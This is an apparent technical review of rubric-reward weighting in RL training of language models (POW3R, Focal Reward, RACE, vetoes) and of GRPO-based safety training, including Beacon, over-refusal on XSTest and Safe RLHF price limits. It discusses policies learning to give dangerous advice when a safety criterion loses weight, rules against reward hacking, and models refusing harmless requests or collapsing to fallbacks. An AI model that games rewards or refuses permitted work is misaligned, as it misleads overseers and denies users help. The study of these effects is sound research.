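A rubric for a medical answer can have a dozen criteria, while a tool call needs only a couple of rewards. A policy learns to satisfy the criteria at different speeds. Tyagi and colleagues, who introduced the labels saturated, mixed and dead, measured how common each state is. They took 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own collection of questions about images such as charts, receipts and photographs. Two off-the-shelf models answered each prompt several times, and a judge model checked every criterion on every answer.

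Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were saturated and 20% to 33% were dead. A criterion's weight made almost no difference to whether it was mixed. On the image questions, 51% of low-weight, 52% of middle-weight and 50% of high-weight criteria were mixed. On HealthBench, the corresponding figures were 59%, 55% and 55%.

Tyagi and colleagues define a criterion's *training pressure* as its share of the reward weight within its category, such as completeness or visual reasoning. Criteria that could not change the model accounted for 45% to 51% of this pressure.

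Weight on criteria that score the same for every response in a group only rescales the reward, and GRPO cancels that rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation. Training signal is lost only if the algorithm skips that division or the criteria that do vary are badly weighted.

The share of saturated criteria also depends on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", where a judge passes an answer that leaves out the required information or action. For example, an answer that vaguely recommends seeing a doctor might pass a criterion that requires specific warning signs. If the judge passes every answer this way, the criterion looks saturated even though the policy has not learned to meet it.

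### Weighting criteria by contrast

The remedy that Tyagi and colleagues propose, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that currently separate the policy's answers. After each pass through the training data, it computes the standard deviation s_j of the verdicts on criterion j for each prompt, and compares it with the weighted average s̄ for the criterion's category:

target factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × s_j / s̄, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

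Every factor starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way to its target after each pass. The method multiplies the human weights by these factors, then rescales the results so that each category keeps the same total weight.

Suppose a category has three equally important criteria with pass rates of 100%, 50% and 0%. Once the factors have fully adjusted, the mixed criterion's share of the category rises from 33% to 53%, and the other two fall to about 24% each. Because the category totals are fixed, the mixed criterion also gains influence relative to mixed criteria in other categories. Without fixed totals, GRPO would cancel the effect of taking weight from constant criteria. GRPO also cancels the 25% to 37% increase in the spread of rewards that the paper reports for POW3R, since the researchers measured the spread before GRPO divides the rewards by it.

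Some HealthBench criteria penalise behaviour such as giving unsafe advice. For training, the researchers turn each penalty into a positive criterion that an answer passes by avoiding the behaviour. If the policy rarely produces that behaviour, almost all of its answers already pass the new criterion.

The table gives average rubric scores on held-out prompts, each from three training runs:

| Data | Model | Before training | Human weights | Equal category totals | POW3R |
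|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Images | Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench | Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench | Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench | Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R scored best in 24 of 30 comparisons, which also covered six outside image benchmarks and *strict completion*, the share of answers that pass every required criterion. However, equal category totals alone account for 29% to 63% of its lead over plain human weights, and these totals don't depend on what the policy has learned. The adaptive factors add 0.8 to 2.2 points.

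The paper also reports that POW3R reaches a given validation score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than the slower of the two other methods at that score, and 2 to 3.5 times fewer than the faster one. Both ranges come from one model on the image data, and the researchers tested the model every 83 steps. Only POW3R reached a validation score of 50.

### Weighting criteria by headroom

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria by how much room for improvement is left. Its judge compares answers in pairs and scores each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The method then uses ordinary weights to turn these scores into wins and losses. An answer's provisional reward R is its wins minus its losses, with clear wins and losses counting double.

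The method then estimates how well the better answers already satisfy each criterion. This estimate, P, is the average score on the criterion as a fraction of 10, with each answer weighted in proportion to e^(R/10). The new weight is

w × (1 − P + ε)^γ

where w is the ordinary weight, ε is a small smoothing constant and γ is 2. After rescaling the weights to their old total, the method works out the wins and losses again and uses them as the final reward. It repeats the whole calculation for every group, so the weights respond immediately to the answers in front of the judge.

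The researchers trained three models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and tested them on six benchmarks, including HealthBench. Focal Reward beat the best fixed-weight method in all 18 comparisons when the ordinary weights came from GPT-4o, and in 17 when it started from equal weights. The better version's average lead was between 1.38 and 2.50 points, depending on the model.

The gains came mostly from criteria on which the untrained model had scored below 5. Focal Reward raised the pass rate on these by 5 to 10 points compared with fixed weights. On easy criteria, where the untrained model had scored above 8.5, the pass rate fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points in general tasks and rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points in science tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that improving performance on the hard criteria did not worsen it on the easy ones. That seems fair on average, but answers failed even the easy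 criteria 10% to 12% of the time, so we can infer little from these criteria about a rule that the policy breaks in 1% of answers.

In an ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model, Focal Reward averaged 48.6 across four general benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for fixed equal weights. Keeping the first set of focal weights throughout training gave 46.0, no better than fixed equal weights. Counting every answer equally towards P gave 46.7, so most of the benefit depended on estimating saturation from the better answers.

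### The disagreement over dead criteria

Weighting by contrast and weighting by headroom both give a saturated criterion less weight, but they treat criteria that almost every answer fails in opposite ways. The table shows the factor for one criterion relative to the factor for a criterion that half of answers pass. The POW3R values assume that these are the only two criteria in the category and that the factors have fully adjusted. The Focal Reward values assume that P equals the pass rate and leave out the smoothing.

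| Pass rate | POW3R | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues support their rule with a theorem that the best weight is proportional to w × H^γ₀, where H is the remaining headroom and γ₀ is a positive constant. But the proof assumes that a criterion's useful signal grows with its headroom in this way. That can't be true of a dead criterion, which has the most headroom and no signal.

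When every answer scores zero on a criterion, the extra weight does little harm because there are no differences for it to multiply. It may even help when one answer finally passes, because Focal Reward gives that success a large weight at once, while POW3R keeps the criterion's weight near its minimum until the next pass through the data. The extra weight causes trouble with graded scores, which are rarely all zero. If a judge gives very poor answers 0, 1 or 2 out of 10 more or less at random, headroom weighting makes those random differences count the most.

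Judge errors can also distort contrast weighting when every answer satisfies a criterion. If the judge wrongly fails 9% of the answers, its verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.29, more than half the maximum of 0.5, and POW3R would treat the criterion as informative. The judge that Tyagi and colleagues used for training agreed with a stronger reference judge on 91.4% of verdicts, although its errors were probably not spread evenly over the criteria. They acknowledge that consistent judge errors would affect how the method redistributes weight among criteria.

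### Writing new criteria when answers tie

No choice of weights can separate answers that pass exactly the same criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* therefore changes the criteria. It first examines an existing approach in which one 8-billion-parameter model alternates, on a fixed schedule, between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. On 100 test prompts, all answers in a group received the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups between steps 200 and 800. By step 1,000, the share had risen to 44%.

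An improving policy would explain the rise but may not be the only cause. The share of rubrics that a program could parse fell from 95% to 82% over the last 200 steps. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so it has a sampling error of about five points.

The paper's own method, RACE, decides what to do from the rewards in each group:

1. If the rewards differ enough, the group trains the policy as usual.
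2. If they are nearly tied and the answers are also worded alike and close in meaning, RACE discards the group, because there is little to tell apart.
3. If they are nearly tied but the answers differ, RACE blames the rubric. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and leaves the group out of the policy update.
4. When high-scoring, nearly tied groups become common enough, initially about 40% of the batch on a running average, training switches to the rubric writer. The writer proposes eight new rubrics for each stored pair and earns a reward for any that separate the two answers in the same order as before.
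5. When the writer stops improving, training returns to the policy.

Keeping the old order protects against rubrics that reverse a sound judgement, but that order may mean little when the old scores were close. If two answers tied, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which one the new rubric should score higher. The paper reports that 5% of the stored pairs it examined had a score difference below 0.025.

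After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. A version that kept RACE's sorting of groups but used fixed phases also scored 71.3, so the timing of the rubric rewrites seems to matter. Even with new rubrics, about 24.5% of groups still had identical rewards, with no upward trend, and in 95.5% of those groups every answer scored at least 0.8. The average spread of rewards within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064 over the run.

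The rubrics became more specific. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a given perimeter, later versions required particular equations and the answer of 144 square units. The rubrics were also better than the fixed schedule's at picking the best answer in five of the six areas of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. In the sixth, safety, they scored 41.6% against 43.5%. The rubric writer learns from whichever pairs the policy's ordinary prompts supply, so it may have trained on few that differed in safety.

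*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used evolving criteria before RACE did, and also has a rule for retiring them. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes an initial set of criteria for each question. During training, the language model reads all the policy's answers to the question and adds up to five criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Some criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying long passages from sources to make the citations look accurate.

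After scoring the answers, the trainer deletes every added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number of the highest. The initial criteria stay in the reward throughout. Training without the added criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on.

In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey article. Some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The added criteria began to penalise the code, and it became less common. A run with only one fixed criterion had no penalty for it.

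If the policy stops writing code, the penalty no longer distinguishes between answers and the trainer deletes it. If the habit returns, the rubric writer has to detect it again. The trainer can also delete a criterion too early. If the policy still breaks a rule in 1% of its answers, most groups of eight contain no violation, so the trainer would probably delete the criterion the next time the question came up.

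### A rule broken once in a hundred answers

Suppose a medical model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers, and the rubric has a criterion against it. A developer would want training to react strongly to that 1%. But with γ = 2, Focal Reward gives this criterion a factor of 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 1/2,500 of the 0.5² = 0.25 it gives a criterion that the model satisfies half the time.

In practice, the factor depends on the group, because Focal Reward computes P from the answers it is comparing. Take eight answers and two criteria with equal ordinary weights, one for safety and one for usefulness. Seven answers are safe and moderately useful. The other is dangerous but more useful. With the paper's settings and no smoothing, the rewards are:

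| Answers | Safety | Usefulness | Reward with ordinary weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 8 | −14 | +14 |
| Seven | 10 | 6 | +2 | −2 |

Under ordinary weights, the dangerous answer ranks last, so it gets only 3% of the weight in the calculation of P. Safety therefore looks 97% satisfied, and its new weight is about 1/200 of the weight on usefulness. Under the new weights, the dangerous answer wins every comparison. Its advantage changes from −2.65 to +2.65, so training makes the dangerous advice more likely. The smoothing constant would have to be above 0.27 to prevent this.

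If the ordinary weights had ranked the dangerous answer first, that answer would have had about 40% of the weight in P, and safety would have kept much more influence. So Focal Reward weakens a rule most when the ordinary weights were already enforcing it. This follows from the published formula, but Huang and colleagues did not test such a case. Their appendix mentions safety constraints only to say that the method may help when a policy still falls short on them.

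POW3R's floor prevents the collapse. Even at the most unequal factors, 0.67 for safety and 1.5 for usefulness, the dangerous answer in the table would total 12.0 and the others 15.7. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a dangerous answer that passes on usefulness would score below a safe one that fails on it, as long as the human weight on safety is at least 2.24 times the weight on usefulness. A safety rule with its own category is better protected, because the category total never shrinks. But the factor comes from earlier passes through the data, so the rule is usually close to its minimum weight when a rare violation appears.

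RACE can exclude the violation from the policy update. In a group of eight where seven answers tie and one scores far lower, 75% of the pairs are tied. This is above the initial limit of 70%, so RACE classes the group as uninformative. If the answers are varied enough, the dangerous one is stored as the worse answer in a pair and helps to train the rubric writer, but the policy learns nothing from it directly. RACE raises the limit while it is setting aside more than 20% of groups, so such groups probably reach the policy later in the run.

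### Vetoes

A developer can keep adaptive weights for ordinary quality and enforce serious rules separately. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that any method of choosing weights can work with any way of combining the scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when a rubric score is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. The standard formula in that paper also replaces negative totals with zero, so breaking another rule doesn't lower a score that penalties have already brought to zero.

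A veto removes the trade-off. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on a set of rules against reward hacking:

reward = ordinary reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n

Each s is 1 if the answer follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation cancels the whole reward, no matter how small the rule's weight would have been or how often answers already follow the rule. In the table, the dangerous answer would score zero and the other seven would keep their points.

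*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate for questions about images. Its rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria.

The gate can be much stricter than it appears because the method first rescales the scores within each group. If every answer is above the threshold on an essential criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1, and anything below 1 counts as partial. An answer slightly below the group's best on two essential criteria therefore gets no credit, even if both original scores were above 0.9. That may be useful when a program counts transcription errors, but it would be harsh if the differences came from random variation in a judge's scoring.

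The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. It also changed the judging and the scoring, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone. Before training, Yu and colleagues dropped every question on which the starting model got at least some credit for every essential criterion in all eight attempts. This left 25% to 60% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The gate therefore couldn't act on dropped questions that the model might have started failing during training.

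Vetoes work badly when they cover too much. Tyagi and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward that, on the image questions, gave credit only to answers that passed every required criterion. All six models ended within 0.2 points of their starting scores, presumably because so few answers received any reward. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a method with hard vetoes averaged 3 to 5 points below the best fixed weights. Both results concern general quality, which a safety veto isn't meant to improve.

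Errors by the judge also affect the score more when a rule is a veto. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers on each of five veto rules, and the errors are independent, about 5% of faultless answers score zero. A developer would want to reserve vetoes for a few rules that the judge can check reliably.

### What the evaluations could detect

Tyagi and colleagues stress that POW3R changes only the training reward. They evaluate the finished models with the original human weights, and on HealthBench they use the official scoring, including the penalties. In principle, a policy that had become less safe would lose points on HealthBench.

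The loss would be very hard to see. Image questions in their data average 8.4 criteria, with a total weight of about 29. If violations of one rule with the maximum weight of 5 rose from 0.1% to 1% of answers, the average score would fall by less than 0.2 points. Strict completion counts only answers that meet every required criterion, but just 20% or so do even after training, so it would also fall by less than 0.2 points if the violations were spread evenly across answers.

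The paper's writing-style category is its closest test of a saturated norm, though it was far from saturated. The researchers say that the untrained model already met most of the criteria in this category, and POW3R still scored slightly above the other methods there. But the validation scores they plot for writing style are only about 0.46 to 0.50, and the verdicts varied nearly as much as those in the other categories.

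The papers on POW3R, Focal Reward and RACE report average scores, pass rates for broad groups of criteria, and how well rubrics separate good answers from bad ones. None of them reports how often a trained policy broke a rule that it had rarely broken before. On a test set of 1,000 prompts, a rise in violations from 0.1% to 1% means ten dangerous answers instead of one, and a developer would have to count violations separately to notice the change.

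## A safety reward for reasoning models

The violations discussed so far have been rare, but many models that reason at length before answering comply with a large share of harmful requests. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how GRPO affects such models, using Qwen3 models and the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Before training, the four models in their main comparison gave harmful answers to between 35% and 57% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. In a preliminary study, each model answered every harmful prompt eight times and earned a reward of 1 for each safe answer and 0 for each unsafe one.

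### Two silent groups with opposite meanings

As in maths, a group of eight answers gives no training signal if all of them are safe or all are unsafe. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero in both cases, even though the safe group's mean is higher.

About half of the groups in the preliminary study were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same violation rate, that rate would have to be about 92% to produce so many. The HarmBench figures are far lower, so the violations were probably concentrated in prompts that nearly always elicit them. These prompts supply the least signal, even though they are where training is most needed.

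The raw rewards still differ between all-safe and all-unsafe groups. Logging separate counts of each, as Verma advised for maths, would keep a developer from assuming that a lack of training signal means the responses are safe.

Every response in a group can be rated safe and still be unhelpful, because a safety judge also passes refusals. Eight refusals to explain how to kill a Python process would earn the same eight points as eight useful explanations.

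Graded safety scores break most ties, but they don't give the policy an example of a safe answer. When every answer in a group is unsafe, GRPO compares them with each other and makes the least unsafe ones more likely.

### More kinds of unsafe answer

On difficult prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training while the answers became more varied in meaning. They call this unsafe diversification and attribute it to the entropy bonus for varied output, which still acts on silent groups along with the KL penalty. If every response within reach is unsafe, the best policy under those two terms is

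π*(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Σ π_ref(y′)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

π_ref is the reference model, and λ_KL and λ_H are the strengths of the penalty and the bonus. Both were 1 in these experiments, so α was ½ and each answer's new probability was proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives three unsafe answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The flattened policy gives them about 70%, 22% and 7% of the time. It is just as unsafe as before, but a filter designed for the most common answer would miss more of its answers.

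The theorem assumes that no safe answer is reachable, and a small change to that assumption changes the conclusion. If the reference gives a safe answer once in 10,000 responses, the same flattening raises the probability of a safe answer to about 0.7%. The share of groups of eight responses with at least one safe answer then rises from 0.08% to about 6%, and GRPO can start to learn. This example is optimistic because, with real text, the flattening also raises the probability of a vast number of other rare responses, most of them incoherent.

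The strength of the two terms matters too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) sets both coefficients to 0.001 for most tokens, which gives the same α but makes both terms a thousand times weaker relative to the reward. With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and there is no flattening.

Reinforcement learning for safety doesn't always make unsafe behaviour more varied. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, and graded scores from a reward model. On harmful prompts, the model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next word) at hesitations such as "wait" and "hmm" fell from 0.24 to 0.09. They measured this while forcing each model to follow the untrained model's reasoning, so it isn't directly comparable with the variety of complete answers.

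### What plain GRPO did to four models

Chen and colleagues, who developed Beacon, report a safety error that averages four percentages: the shares of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refuses.

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 1.88 |
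| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 6.27 |

Plain GRPO raised the average rate of harmful answers for only one model, Qwen3-4B, and only because of one benchmark. The model's rate rose from 8.31% to 31.95% on StrongREJECT but fell from 38.21% to 32.56% on HarmBench and from 43.00% to 34.45% on WildJailbreak. One bad result among twelve is weak evidence that GRPO makes models less safe.

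The result is still interesting because Qwen3-4B already handled almost 92% of the StrongREJECT prompts safely, and training meant to strengthen this behaviour weakened it. The flattening formula points to one possible cause: an entropy bonus also acts in all-safe groups, where it moves probability towards the rarer unsafe answers. With only one safe answer and one unsafe answer, an α of ½ would raise the unsafe answer's probability from 8.3% to 23%. In practice, mixed groups would counteract this. The explanation remains a guess, because the larger Qwen3 model halved its unsafe-answer rate on the same benchmark, from 4.47% to 2.24%.

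General fixes for silent groups didn't help. On Qwen3-8B, the error was 16.10 with GDPO, 16.09 with NGRPO and 16.54 with MDP-GRPO, all slightly worse than with plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that restoring some relative signal is not enough for safety training.

### Teaching with a safe example

Beacon adds a supervised term that doesn't depend on differences between the policy's own answers. For each harmful prompt, it trains the policy to make every token of a safe reference response, including the reasoning, more likely. This provides a training signal even if all eight of the policy's own answers are unsafe. As with supervised fine-tuning in general, the gradient is largest when the policy is unlikely to give the reference response.

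The term also keeps acting when all eight answers are safe. It fades only as the policy learns to reproduce the reference, so it can continue to support a norm after the reward no longer provides a training signal. However, it pulls the policy towards one wording, usually a refusal, even if the policy already has a better safe answer.

The references come from *ThinkSafe*, in which Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell a frozen copy of the model that the next prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction. This works only if the model can already recognise harm when told to look for it.

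The instruction is essential. In a comparison run without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing that filter, so the data consisted mainly of prompts the model already reliably handled safely. On Qwen3-8B, the safety error rose from 19.6 to 21.3 without the instruction and fell to 4.5 with it.

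Another way to use an example is to add it to the batch of responses being compared. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies models that never give up on problems they can't solve (a 0% refusal rate), so a reward for giving up had nothing to reinforce. The method copies each failed attempt, changes the copy so that it ends by giving up, and adds it to the batch. The failure scores −1 and the copy scores 0, a contrast that sampling alone would almost never have produced.

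### The other parts of Beacon

Beacon also filters the policy's own responses. It ranks the eight responses by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, then keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps and discards the fourth. The filter always keeps a lone violation, because it belongs to the pair with the largest gap. Discarding two safe responses raises the violation's share of the total push from 50% to 58%. In a silent group, every gap is zero and the filter has no effect.

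The remaining two parts protect helpfulness. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score from a reward model. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for usefulness and 0.60 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80. The refusal would get the higher reward if only safety counted, but under this rule it gets 0.55 and the helpful answer gets 0.83.

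Beacon applies an additional KL anchor to harmless prompts only, because on harmful prompts it would pull the policy back towards unsafe behaviour. Harmful prompts still receive a KL penalty, however, because the underlying GRPO objective already includes one of equal strength on all prompts.

### Which part does the work

Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Safety error | XSTest refusals |
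|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.88 | 1.20% |
| Without the filter | 5.42 | 1.40% |
| Without safe references | 4.68 | 1.60% |
| Without the reward for harmless prompts | 2.04 | 7.80% |
| Without the anchor on harmless prompts | 2.25 | 6.60% |
| Filter and safe references only | 2.36 | 14.40% |
| Filter only | 5.16 | 10.20% |

Removing the filter reduced safety the most, slightly more than removing the references. This fits poorly with the theory behind the method, because the filter can't help with silent groups. The safety figures also need some caution, because the 14.40% refusals in one row would alone add 3.6 points to the four-part average, but the table gives a total of 2.36. The column must therefore mean something different in at least that row.

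Comparing Beacon with Lee and colleagues' method, which uses the same references without reinforcement learning, gives a clearer estimate. Their method reduced the safety error to 5.05 on Qwen3-4B and 4.50 on Qwen3-8B, achieving about 85% of Beacon's improvement on each model. The references were less effective on the DeepSeek models, leaving errors of 29.46 and 19.09, higher than plain GRPO's 24.69 and 16.12.

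References also save computation. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues lowered the error from 48.2 to 29.7 in about three hours, including data generation. GRPO took 21 hours to reach 37.0.

Jia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about supervised examples. With the same prompts, their reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests, from 40% to 58%, while supervised training raised it to 51%. But their supervised examples came from STAR-1, which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, STAR-1 left Qwen3-8B with an error of 15.44, almost the same as plain GRPO, while the model's own references brought it to 4.50. So the disagreement may come more from who wrote the examples than from supervised training itself.

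### Refusing harmless requests

A safety reward on its own never penalises a needless refusal. Helpfulness then produces no signal because nobody included it in the reward, and it can decline for the whole run without any correction. XSTest measures this with harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table sets its refusal rates beside the average rate of harmful answers on the other three benchmarks:

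| Model | Harmful answers before | After GRPO | After Beacon | XSTest refusals before | After GRPO | After Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, 8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

With plain GRPO, but not with Beacon, models whose harmful answers declined more also refused more harmless prompts. With GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved the most on safety and ended up refusing a quarter of XSTest prompts.

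The four-part average partly hides over-refusal, which makes up only a quarter of it. A model that refused everything would have a safety error of 25, well below the starting errors of both DeepSeek models. Jia and colleagues couldn't detect over-refusal at all, because AIR-Bench counts every refusal as a success and they didn't test borderline harmless requests.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They gave it a short round of supervised training on safe reasoning, dropped the prompts it already handled well because these gave almost no gradient, and then trained it with GRPO. XSTest refusals rose from 3% to 42%. When they added harmless prompts with a reward for helpful answers, refusals were only 10%, while the share of safe answers fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

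A model that refuses few of XSTest's harmless prompts can still refuse many in other tests. The same improved model refused 18% of the harmless prompts in OKTest and 39% of those in FalseReject. XSTest also has only 250 harmless prompts, so Beacon's 1.2% is three refusals.

Adding a second reward can cause new problems once the safety reward saturates. Kim and Kumar wanted a model to consider harmful interpretations of a request before giving a safe answer, so that it could recognise harmless ones. They rewarded harmful reasoning and safe answers together. The safety of the answers soon levelled off, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, and the answers to ordinary requests became less helpful. When they skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, the reasoning became less harmful instead, because in the remaining responses safer reasoning went with safer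 answers.

Kim and Kumar computed separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applied each only to its own tokens. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to help, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded on the answer alone.

### When falling back becomes the default

Over-refusal is hard to undo once it is nearly universal. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* for a general kind of *fallback*, a safe action that a model takes instead of attempting a task. In their setup, success earns 1, an error earns 0, and the fallback earns c, a value between 0 and 1. They studied fallbacks such as saying "I don't know", but their results should also apply to refusals that earn partial credit.

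Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error on one prompt, and let g_S, g_F and g_E be the average directions in parameter space that make each outcome more likely. The expected reward is p_S + c·p_F. Because the probabilities always sum to one, its gradient can be written without the fallback term:

∇J = (1 − c) p_S g_S − c p_E g_E

If the policy falls back 99% of the time, p_S and p_E add up to 0.01, so both terms are tiny. In general, the length of the gradient is at most G(1 − p_F), where G is the length of the longest of the three directions, so the policy may move extremely slowly even towards a far better option.

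A policy can get into this position by following the reward correctly. In one experiment, an agent could try to reach the goal of a maze or walk to a safe square nearby. At first it reached the goal about 20% of the time, so a guaranteed reward of 0.4 for the safe square was worth more than an attempt. GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, soon produced agents that always chose the safe square and never learned to solve the maze. With RLOO, lowering the safe square's reward to 0.1 made the agent stop using it. Entropy bonuses of various strengths didn't solve the problem with either algorithm.

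Arora and colleagues' remedy is to maximise logarithms of probabilities instead:

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The gradient of log p_S is g_S, with no factor of p_S to shrink it. If the probability of success is 1% and c is 0.4, the coefficient on g_S rises from 0.006 to 0.6. In practice, the algorithm replaces the probabilities with counts from the sampled group, so each success gets more weight when successes are rarer.

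With this objective, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21% of its maths training problems and answered "I don't know" to 58%, while RLOO produced a model that always abstained. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a 4-billion-parameter model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without any reward for playing safe, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

The proof concerns the expected gradient, but a real run still needs to sample a success. If every response in a group is a fallback, they all get the same weight and the group provides no training signal. In the maze with c at 0.8, training still collapsed to the safe square with groups of 16 or 32 attempts, but not with groups of 64. For a harmless prompt that a policy almost always refuses, a supervised example of a helpful answer would provide a signal even when every sampled response is a refusal.

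## A safety limit with an adjustable price

With a fixed-weight safety reward, developers decide before training how much safety counts relative to helpfulness. They can instead set a limit on harm and let training adjust the weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. The weight falls while the policy is safer than required and rises when it is less safe.

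### The limit and its price

Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harm rankings and safety labels. C gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response a policy might give, so they limited the average cost instead. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this limit into part of the objective:

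average R − λ × (average C − limit)

The multiplier λ, which can't be negative, acts as the price of harm. It sets how much extra helpfulness a response needs to make up for one more point of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price. The standard update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average C − limit))

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while average harm exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while it doesn't.

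For example, let the cost be the number of harmful responses per 100, with a limit of 2 and α = 0.25. Suppose that training for helpfulness alone would add 2 harmful responses per 100 in each round, and that a price of 1 exactly offsets this. Starting from 4 harmful responses and a price of 1.5, the sequence is:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
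| Harmful per 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Price after update | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 1.57 |

The high price reduces harm to zero by round 5. The price then falls, harm returns, and by round 8 the price is rising again.

### Limits that cost nothing

If the policy and the price settle, either the price is zero or average harm sits exactly at the limit. This condition is called *complementary slackness*:

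λ × (average C − limit) = 0

If the policy would stay within a limit anyway, the limit's price is zero and deleting it would change nothing. The price stays positive when the limit is holding the policy back, and deleting the limit would then let harm rise. In the example, the policy settles at 2 harmful responses per 100, with a price of 1. If making the policy more helpful didn't also make it more harmful, and the rate stayed at 1 per 100, the price would fall from 1.5 to zero in six rounds and stay there.

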